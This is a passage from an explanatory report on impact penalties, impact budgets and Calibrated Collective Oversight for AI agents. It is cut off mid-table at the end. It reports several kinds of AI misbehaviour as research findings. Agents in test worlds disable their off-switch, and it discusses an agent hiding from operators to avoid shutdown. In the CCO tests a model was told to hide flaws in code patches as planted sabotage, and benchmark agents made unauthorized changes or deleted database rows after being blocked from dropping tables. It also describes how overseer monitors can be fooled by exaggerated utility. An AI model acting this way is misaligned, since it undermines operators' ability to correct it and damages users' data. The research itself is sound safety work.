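where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the agent needs and γ is the discount. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0.

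An obvious penalty would be 1 − reach(s, s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. It measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But any irreversible action brings this penalty to its maximum of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. If the task itself requires something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the agent has no further reason to be careful. Relative reachability therefore looks at all states:

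d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ over x of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. The formula gives the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. It ignores gains, because the maximum turns negative differences into 0.

Suppose a room contains two vases, and a state records only which of them are broken, so there are four possible states. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four. Without discounting, breaking one vase leaves two states within reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized less than twice as much as breaking one. A designer who wants a hundred vases to count a hundred times as much as one has to change the formula, for example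 by giving some states more weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback.

**Attainable utility preservation**, or AUP, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. These are reward functions that the agent does not try to maximize but uses to measure its abilities. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the earlier Q(s, a) with that goal's reward in place of the task reward. The penalty in *Conservative Agency* is

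Penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ again stands for doing nothing. The agent receives its task reward minus λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s). Scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter, and λ is the penalty weight.

AUP penalizes any change in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with many goals, probably including whatever the designer actually wanted. The auxiliary set of goals therefore need not include the correct one, and even randomly generated goals helped in small test worlds.

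Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the run. The agent can then achieve nothing more, so every auxiliary value falls to zero and the penalty equals the scale. After scaling, finishing is worth 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 will never finish.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because designers need to be able to correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators gains a great deal of ability compared with the baseline. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize the agent for hiding. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also make it harder for the agent to bring about desirable changes.

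**The future-task method** gives the agent an extra reward instead of a penalty. It treats the current task as the first of two and asks how well the agent could carry out an unknown second task in the world it leaves behind. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, each possible second task i consists of reaching one particular state. The extra reward is

r(s) = β × D(s) × Σ over i of F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

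Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to complete task i from state s, and F(i) is the probability of that task. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Breaking a vase lowers the reward because the agent can no longer complete any task that needs the vase.

This version encourages interference. If a customer eats the sushi, tasks involving sushi become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away. The researchers therefore add a baseline, an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. The agent earns credit for a future task only once both have completed it, which changes the last term to

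E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))].

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a task would take two steps in the baseline world. If the agent's actions make it take five steps, the task's value falls from 0.81 to 0.59. If they make it take one step, the value stays at 0.81, because the imaginary agent still needs two. If nobody can complete the task in the baseline world, as with the eaten sushi, its value is zero whatever the agent does. In a world without chance, this method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, but it also justifies the formula by deriving it from the assumption that people will want other things done later.

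| Measure | What it penalizes | Are gains in ability penalized? | Recommended baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | States becoming harder to reach | No | Stepwise inaction |
| Attainable utility preservation | Any change in the ability to achieve auxiliary goals | Yes | Stepwise inaction |
| Future tasks | Later tasks becoming harder than they would have been | No | Inaction from the start |

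### The paint example

Turner worked through a small example of AUP by hand on his blog, TurnTrout. An agent stands next to a bucket of paint and a closet that it can enter but not leave. It can do nothing, enter the closet, or knock over the bucket, which paints the neighboring square. Its task is to paint that square.

The four auxiliary goals are that the square is painted, the square is not painted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside it. A goal has a value of 1 if the agent can still achieve it within a few steps and 0 otherwise. This early version of AUP averages the changes in these values and divides the result by N × unit, where N is the impact budget (here 1) and unit is the impact of a small reference action (here 0.5).

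| | Do nothing | Paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can still have the square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Can still have it unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Can still be in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can still be outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Scaled penalty (average ÷ 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Task utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final score | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

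Doing nothing leaves all four goals open, since the agent can still paint or enter the closet later. Painting rules out the goal of an unpainted square. Entering the closet rules out two goals, because the agent can no longer reach the paint or get back out. The agent paints because the task utility of 1 is greater than the scaled penalty of 0.5.

An agent without a penalty would also paint first, so the penalty only makes a difference at the next step. Once the square is painted, an agent without a penalty has no preference between standing still and walking into the closet. Entering the closet would rule out one more goal, being outside. By the same calculation, that increases the penalty by another 0.5 and brings no benefit, so the penalized agent stays where it is.

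The example also shows how N × unit acts as a budget. Painting has an impact of 1/4, and the budget is 1/2. If N × unit were less than 1/4, the scaled penalty for painting would be more than 1, and the agent would do nothing.

An impact penalty can limit a whole run only if the agent keeps track of the penalties it has already incurred. Turner imagines a button that carries a small penalty each time the agent presses it. If the button keeps failing to produce the expected result, an agent that ignores past penalties when it judges each new plan could keep pressing indefinitely. Turner therefore subtracts the penalties for past actions from the score of any plan that involves further action, but not from the score of doing nothing. This correction makes the penalty work like a budget rather than a per-action or per-plan limit.

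### Objections and replies

The paint example works the same way whether or not anyone wants the square painted. If the designer had specified the wrong task, the agent would still paint it. A measure that ignores values also discourages good changes and may not reflect how bad the harmful ones are.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant, earning reward for production and losing points for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The penalty favors the toxic reaction because it releases less mass. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help, since a high weight leads the AI to shut the plant down and a low one allows the toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

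One reply is to put values into the measure, for example through auxiliary goals that depend on clean water. But the designer then has to describe what matters, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. A commenter in the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* similarly argues that dividing a problem in two helps only if people can solve the parts separately, and doubts that anyone can solve impact separately from the rest of alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want.

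Naiff and Goel reply that impact is still easier to specify than value. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it has a large impact. If they also disagree about the impact, a designer can use the highest estimate, because overestimating impact prevents some useful work but does not cause harm. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna tentatively suggested that a separate term for impact might make an agent's objective easier for people to interpret, even if the agent learned that term from human preferences. These arguments support using impact as a rough safeguard, but they don't help with the chemical plant, where the measure ranks two options in the wrong order.

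Stepwise baselines can also miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes a broken vase too. Turner and colleagues calculate how large the error can be for an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch immediately gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the next step. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of γ = 0.996.

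The usual remedy is to predict further ahead. The agent compares what it predicts would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for a while with what would happen if it did nothing all along. In the off-switch example, the agent is still running in one case and shut down in the other, so the penalty is large. Turner and colleagues compare the two outcomes at a single later moment, which leaves out anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant steps.

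Looking ahead requires a good model of the world. It also introduces an error, because the agent assumes that it will do nothing after the action it is evaluating. It therefore cannot take a jump and plan the landing, as Lindner and colleagues put it. Likewise, an agent that takes a website offline for a minute to update it would receive the penalty for leaving it offline. They suggest assuming instead that the agent continues with its actual plan. This would suit most tool-using agents better, but the estimate would then depend on whether the agent finishes what it started.

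A third weakness is that an agent may act through something it has built. AUP and the reachability measures describe what the agent itself can do, but a separate program can have abilities that the agent lacks. According to Naiff and Goel, acting through such a program can get around a penalty for gaining ability, but does not by itself get around a penalty for losing it. The same applies if the agent persuades a person to act on its behalf. Penalizing only losses is not enough either, because a very powerful agent can do great damage while keeping its own options open.

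Measures that describe the world instead of the agent, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of quantities, count a change no matter who makes it, but someone has to choose which quantities to include.

All these measures also depend on the agent's own predictions. As an agent learns more, its idea of a small impact may drift away from the human one. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could have an incentive to change its model of the world so that its actions appear harmless. They found little research on either problem. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the reply that an agent committed to low impact would make sure its future versions shared that commitment, but they do not find it fully reassuring.

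They also worry that a strict penalty could rule out all useful work, since even the news that an AI had done something might affect the world. They propose exempting the intended result from the penalty. For example, an AI might pick one of a thousand stocks, a choice that would otherwise be made at random. The world with the AI then has to resemble the one in which the random draw happened to pick the best stock. That outcome had a 1 in 1,000 chance anyway, so the AI can make it much more likely without changing much else. This works for a single recommendation with a clear measure of success, but it is hard to see how to extend it to an agent that makes hundreds of varied tool calls.

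### Turner's later reservations

In a post on TurnTrout, Turner listed reasons to doubt that impact measures will help much with AI safety, each of which he either agreed with or thought a reasonable critic might raise. Companies under competitive pressure may drop safeguards that slow training or make it more expensive. Low-impact agents may be hard to use for anything worthwhile. And if people can build powerful AI but cannot align it, a single developer who sets the limit too loosely or removes it could undo everyone else's caution.

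The post also quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects things to go wrong gradually as people come to rely on AI systems they do not understand. He asks in what sense such a failure would have a higher impact than the results people intended. These doubts are about the future of AI as a whole, and most matter less to a shop that wants to limit its losses from one agent.

Another of Turner's reservations does affect ordinary agents. His post with the paint example treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals. He has since added a warning to the post, and he now calls this view a misconception. He thinks reward works more like a setting for how strongly each training example changes the model, and that a trained model does not necessarily try to maximize reward.

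If Turner is right, adding an impact penalty to the training reward may make an agent more careful, but the agent won't necessarily calculate the penalty when it acts. An agent is guaranteed never to choose a plan with an impact above 1/μ only if it picks the option with the highest U. An external control can use the same impact measure regardless of how the agent chooses its actions.

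## Experiments with impact penalties

Researchers first tested impact penalties in simulated worlds, where they built the penalty into the agent's reward. The designers of each world defined a harm in advance but left it out of the reward, so they could check whether the penalty prevented it.

### Five small worlds

For *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues placed agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time, for at most 20 steps. An agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, usually by reaching a goal square. It lost 2 points on a hidden score if it caused the side effect that the world was meant to test. There were five worlds:

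- **Options:** a crate stands in the way, and the agent can push it into a corner, where it will stay for good.
- **Damage:** a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent can bump into them.
- **Correction:** the agent faces shutdown within two steps unless it disables its off-switch.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and can then put it back.
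- **Interference:** a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent can block it.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The researchers compared several versions of AUP with relative reachability and with an agent that had no penalty.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
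| AUP, stepwise inaction | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, starting state | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, penalizing only losses of ability | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, without a model of the world | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

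Every penalty prevented the crate and collision accidents. The agent without a penalty passed the last two worlds because it had no penalty to avoid. A penalty with a poorly chosen baseline can therefore introduce faults that an ordinary agent doesn't have.

The table is better evidence about design choices than about which measure is best. Relative reachability was run with the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five worlds if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalized gains. They also note that it passes Offset if distant states count as much as near ones.

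Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in Options, which supports the idea behind AUP that a harmful action interferes with many goals at once.

In Options, side effects returned when the penalty weight was very small. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the weight gradually, a procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein distrust. The procedure worked here because there was a range of weights at which the agent did its task and avoided side effects. Most of these agents planned with a perfect model of their world. The AUP agent without one had to learn from 6,000 practice runs, and it disabled its off-switch.

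### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent moves through the grid, creating or destroying cells, and patterns can change chaotically after it touches them. SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in a gridworld. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced it as a benchmark for side effects in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), and wrote that measures such as AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

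The agent earned reward for building gray patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns did not affect its reward, and damage to them counted as the side effect. The researchers scored this damage by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 points to the side-effect score.

The environment had too many states for the agent to learn how well it could achieve dozens of random goals, so the researchers used one auxiliary goal instead. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to raise this number, which had no obvious meaning. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal. It then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, during which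 the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning method, without any penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

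Surprisingly, the penalty increased reward. The AUP agent also learned faster once the penalty began, so the researchers suspect that the penalty happened to guide its learning. An agent with a simpler penalty on every difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks, where little changes unless the agent acts, but it earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, this agent wandered around and usually earned nothing.

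The penalty weight again had a narrow useful range. At a maximum of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals helped in the gridworlds, but using four or eight worked poorly here, and the researchers could not explain why. They also tested most agents in the worlds they had trained them in. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds but stayed below PPO's.

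These experiments show that a penalty can prevent harm that nobody described to the agent. They provide less evidence about an agent with access to a company's systems. The SafeLife researchers used a simulator to calculate the baseline, and they scored only one kind of harm. No one tried to trick the agents, and an AUP agent can still cause expensive damage while it is learning.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

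*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language models. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), works outside the model and needs no training. CCO bases the penalty on scores from other models instead of on the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. These models, called overseers, can be weaker than the agent. CCO also adjusts the penalty weight automatically.

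At each step, the agent proposes several actions, each with a utility U(s, a) that measures how useful it seems. One option is always a safe default a₀, such as asking a person. Each overseer i gives every option a score qᵢ, and the penalty is the summed difference from the default:

Δ(s, a) = Σ over i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

CCO chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where λ is the penalty weight. The penalty applies to a harmful action as long as the overseers score that action differently from the default, even if they disagree on what the agent should do.

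Suppose the shop's agent is handling a complaint, and three overseers score each option from 0 to 1. These figures are invented.

| | Ask a person (default) | Refund $100 | Delete the customer table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Overseers' scores | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Penalty Δ | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Final score at λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | **1.0** |
| Final score at λ = 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.84** | 0.34 |
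| Final score at λ = 4 | **0.2** | 0.1 | −7.8 |

At a weight of 0 the agent deletes the table, at 0.3 it issues the refund, and at 4 it asks a person. After each action, CCO observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α).

Here α is the average loss the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a full loss raises the weight by 0.285, and an action without a loss lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the increase from one harmful action, which allows about one harmful action in 20.

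The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After n actions,

average loss = α + (λₙ − λ₀)/(ηn),

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λₙ the weight after n actions. Let λ̄ be the weight at which the agent always chooses the default. Above λ̄ there are no losses, so the weight can only fall. It can therefore exceed λ̄ by at most one adjustment, η, which gives

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n.

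The last term shrinks as the agent takes more actions. If every decision were like the one in the table, λ̄ would be 3.5, the weight at which asking a person ties with the refund. With the weight starting at zero and η = 0.3, the average loss could exceed the target by at most 4.2 percentage points after 300 actions and 1.3 points after 1,000.

This holds for any sequence of situations, even if an adversary chooses them, as long as the default never causes a loss and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. If they barely notice a harmful action, λ̄ becomes very large and the start-up period very long. An agent that rates its own proposals could have the same effect by exaggerating their utility.

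### Results in software repair and text games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems in open-source software. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, or proposed code changes, with different amounts of effort. The patch with the least effort was the safe default. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the patches after seeing four random files from the project. The loss was 1 if CCO chose a patch with a planted flaw and 0 otherwise.

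| Rule for choosing a patch | Harmful patches deployed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

CCO kept the rate of harmful patches near or below the target, but lost a lot of useful work. With a 5% target, it gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points between the default and the most thorough patch.

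Choosing randomly between the default patch and the most thorough one would have worked almost as well as CCO. An operator who ignored the overseers and took the most thorough patch 9.1% of the time, and the default otherwise, would deploy a harmful patch in 5.0% of cases (0.091 × 55%) and solve about 13.5% of the problems, or 41 of them, compared with 43 for CCO. At the other targets, CCO's advantage over this kind of random choice is between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. The main comparison also leaves out the rule of always taking the middle patch, which never contained a planted flaw.

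CCO can meet its target with poor overseers because the update rule becomes stricter after each loss. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.4 models, the rate of harm was 7.1% with a single overseer and 4.7% with ten, against a target of 5%. Better overseers should mainly help the agent do more useful work at the same rate of harm.

CCO's advantage over a coin is clearer when the risk changes, because an operator has to know the risk to weight the coin correctly. In another test, the chance of a planted flaw rose from 20% to 80% for 100 problems and then fell back. With a 5% target, CCO deployed harmful patches in 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8% of cases before, during and after the increase. A majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold did so in 8.8%, 18.2% and 4.6%.

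The second benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of text adventure games in which players can gain an advantage by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games while five Haiku overseers each watched for one type of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The default was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted any violations beyond that minimum. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

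| Rule for choosing an action | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| CCO, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| CCO, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| CCO, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In the first game, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much reward as the agent without a penalty and committed far fewer violations. In the second, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth. The agent with a 5% target slightly exceeded it in both games, which the researchers suggest happened because 100 steps were too few for the start-up term to fade.

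The test made the problem easier than it would be in practice. Sonnet itself counted the violations for every available action, and that count determined both the default and the loss. An operator with such a count could use it to rule out harmful actions directly.

### Frequency, size and feedback

CCO limits the average loss per action. If each loss is 0 or 1, as in the software test, this limits how often harm occurs, so a minor flaw counts as much as a disastrous one.

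Overman and Bayati compared CCO with ordinary AUP by simulating an agent crossing a landscape where it could harm wildlife, which was more plentiful in summer than in winter. Both methods caused harm in roughly 23% of steps, and CCO earned more reward, 70 against 62. But in the sample runs they describe, one for each season, CCO's total harm was 61 in summer and 55 in winter, while AUP's was 88 and 19. CCO did slightly more harm across the two seasons, 116 against 107, because it took more risks in winter.

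The formula also accepts losses between 0 and 1, so the shop could divide each loss in dollars by $200,000, the cost of losing the customer table. A 5% target would then allow an average loss of $10,000 per action. To bring the average down to $10, the shop would need a target of 0.005%, which would still allow the agent to delete the table once every 20,000 actions. Unlike a budget that runs out, CCO keeps allowing new losses as long as the agent runs.

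CCO also adjusts to a danger only after something has gone wrong. In the game tests the weight started at zero, and at that weight the shop's agent would delete the customer table on its first action. Starting with a high weight would prevent this, but the weight would then fall with every harmless action. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with checks on each action.

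The need for feedback may be an even greater obstacle. The researchers knew which patches contained flaws because they had planted them, but a company might discover a hidden flaw months later or never. Short delays matter little, since a delay of at most D actions adds only D/n to the bound. Random errors in the feedback average out over time, but systematic errors don't. If a company notices only half of all harmful actions, CCO will keep the observed rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%.

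### Side effects in ordinary work

The software test measured sabotage that the researchers had ordered. Other experiments in 2026 measured how often language-model agents cause harm without being told to. These experiments show what an impact penalty would have to prevent, although they did not test one.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user authorized, and a program counts any other change as a side effect. In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested also commented on a related internal ticket, which counts as a side effect although it probably did little harm.

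The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first, and 8.4% otherwise. Checking only whether the agent finished its task would miss many of these cases, since 4.1% of successful runs on unambiguous tasks included an unauthorized change. Success rates were also a poor measure of how careful a model was. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

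On 115 of the riskier tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. This reduced these side effects by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points. Telling the models to list all planned changes before making them lowered task completion by less, but it clearly reduced side effects in only one of the three models.

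*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. It gave 13 models 716 programming tasks in isolated copies of software projects, then checked the commands and the final state of the files, with a language model as an additional judge. In 186 tasks, the request was legitimate and nobody was attacking the agent, but the agent could choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database instead of changing one part. Agents caused or recommended something harmful in 68.3% of these runs, excluding runs in which they could not do the task or refused unnecessarily. Where files in the project warned against the requested action, the rate was 82.5%. These rates do not estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because every task contained a hazard.

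*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) measures how much harm remains after recovery, which neither benchmark does. Using a simulated shop, the researchers gave small open models tasks such as freeing disk space, marked a sample of records as protected, and checked which were still missing after the database's own recovery tools had run. On Cassandra, a database that saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table, agents destroyed protected records in 14.4% of trials, but recovery restored them all. On MySQL, the loss was permanent in 15.3% of trials. In about half of those, only a backup copy was lost, and the researchers had cleared a change log that might have helped with recovery. Still, an estimate of impact based only on the agent's command would miss the difference between a temporary and a permanent loss.

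Narrower permissions reduced permanent losses on MySQL from 15.3% to 6.9%, mainly by protecting the backup copy. Losses of original records fell only from 7.2% to 6.7%, because agents could still delete individual rows. In 8 of 36 trials, MySQL blocked an agent from emptying or removing a table to free space, and the agent deleted rows from that table instead.

The agents' own reports would also be a poor source of feedback for a method like CCO. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, the agent gave no usable account of the damage, mostly because it reached its 15-turn limit before it could report.

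## Budgets that charge each action for its likely damage

An impact budget forbids any action whose estimated damage exceeds the remaining budget, however much the agent would gain from it, whereas a penalty only makes a harmful action less attractive to the agent.

### Why a penalty is not a cap

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) compares two ways to limit an agent that chooses between plans. Let u be a plan's utility and I its impact. Under a hard constraint, the agent picks the plan with the highest u among those with an impact of at most R. Under a penalty, it picks the plan with the highest u − I/R. Here R takes the place of 1/μ in the earlier formula and sets how much extra impact the agent will accept for one more unit of utility.

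A penalized agent prefers a more harmful plan b to a plan a as soon as

R > (I_b − I_a) / (u_b − u_a).

If utility has no upper limit, a large enough gain outweighs any amount of impact, so Armstrong and Levinstein require a limit. Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, preferred a constraint for the same reason. Turner replied that utility in his model runs only from 0 to 1, but a designer then has to make sure the agent's reward really is limited.

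Even with limited utility, a penalty can make the agent skip the plan its operator wants, as in the earlier example of the careful and drastic plans. Under a hard constraint, the careful plan becomes available at R = 10 and the drastic one at R = 20, so an operator who raises R slowly sees the careful plan first.

TurnTrout works out when it is safe to loosen a penalty gradually by raising R. Suppose every catastrophic plan has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best reasonable plan has 0.3 more utility than the worst. The agent then cannot choose a catastrophic plan until R is at least 10 × 0.3 = 3 times the value at which it first chooses a reasonable one. A hard constraint guarantees a margin of 10 times. TurnTrout still concentrates on the penalty, partly because it tends to delay catastrophic plans further as R rises. Neither version helps an operator who starts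 with R too high, since the agent then picks the plan with the most utility.

### Limits on expected cost

Reinforcement learning has a standard model for agents with limits, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy that will

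maximize E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ B,

where rₜ is the reward and cₜ the cost at step t. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) sets out the general form and its main properties.

The limit applies to the average over many runs, not to each run. Suppose the shop limits its agent to an expected loss of $1,000 per run. An agent that deletes the customer table in one run out of 200, and otherwise loses nothing, has an expected loss of 0.005 × $200,000 = $1,000. It meets the limit, although each deletion costs the shop $200,000.

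A fixed penalty cannot always reproduce even this weaker kind of limit. Suppose a $300 goodwill payment earns the agent one point of reward, and the shop allows an average cost of $100 per complaint. The best policy within the limit pays in a third of cases, chosen at random. With a penalty of less than 1/300 of a point per dollar, the agent always pays, and with a higher penalty it never does. At exactly 1/300 it has no preference, so it might pay every time and spend three times the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that this happens whenever the best policy requires randomness.

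*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the desired policy. It solves this by letting the penalty weight change over time and including that weight in what the agent observes. Calibrated Collective Oversight also uses a changing weight, and its guarantee, too, covers only the average loss.

### Carrying past damage forward

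McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter limit, which the agent must respect at every step of every run:

P(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every step k) = 1.

They prove that the best policy under an expected-cost limit can exceed this budget by an arbitrarily large amount. An operator could lower the expected-cost limit until no run exceeds the budget, but the resulting policy may give up almost all of the reward.

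Whoever enforces the stricter limit has to know how much of the budget the agent has already used. Suppose the shop has $1,000 left and receives two warranty claims. Each will cost either nothing or $600, and the agent learns which only after accepting the claim. It can safely accept the first, but it can safely accept the second only if the first cost nothing, because two $600 claims would total $1,200. An agent that does not know what the first claim cost must always refuse the second or risk exceeding the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies without this information can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

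Impact measures do not provide this record by themselves. Under stepwise inaction, for example, damage from earlier steps becomes part of the baseline, so later comparisons do not count it.

The agent only has to remember the total cost so far, not each cost separately. McMahan and Zhu add this running total to the state and allow only actions whose highest possible cost still fits into the budget. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find the best policy. Earlier papers used the same idea. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) covers damage that comes in single units and adds the number of units the agent can still cause to the state. *Saute RL* (2022) tracks the remaining safety budget, so the agent can learn to act more carefully as the budget runs low. Because the budget is part of the starting state, one trained agent can work with budgets of different sizes.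 A 2022 method called Simmer also varies the budget during training, according to the overview in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026).

Checking each action against the remaining budget doesn't account for the actions that must follow. An agent could take a first step that fits the budget and then find that every way of continuing would exceed it. McMahan and Zhu show that this cannot happen if the agent always has an available action that uses none of the budget. Doing nothing is such an action for most tool calls, except where stopping halfway does harm.

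Choosing the most useful set of actions that fits within a budget is also hard. It is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items that a bag can hold. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This affects how much useful work the agent gets done, but the cap still holds because enforcing it only requires adding up the charges.

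### How an impact budget works

An external control can enforce such a budget on an agent that was never trained to respect one. Mohammadi proposes a procedure borrowed from databases, with four steps:

1. **Estimate.** The control calculates the charge, a cautious upper bound on what the action could lose.
2. **Compare.** It adds the charge to all confirmed losses and all open reservations. If the sum exceeds the budget, it refuses the action.
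3. **Reserve.** Otherwise, it sets the charge aside before the action starts.
4. **Settle.** Once the outcome is known, it confirms the actual loss and returns the rest to the budget.

Suppose the shop's agent has a budget of $1,000. It has already lost $700, and a second copy of the agent has reserved $60. The agent now tries to refund $200 for a jacket that the customer promises to send back. The shop may be able to resell the jacket, but the cautious estimate counts the full $200 as a loss in case the jacket never arrives. The total is $700 + $60 + $200 = $960, which is within the budget, so the control reserves $200 and sends the refund.

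| What happens next | Loss confirmed | Returned to the budget |
|---|---|---|
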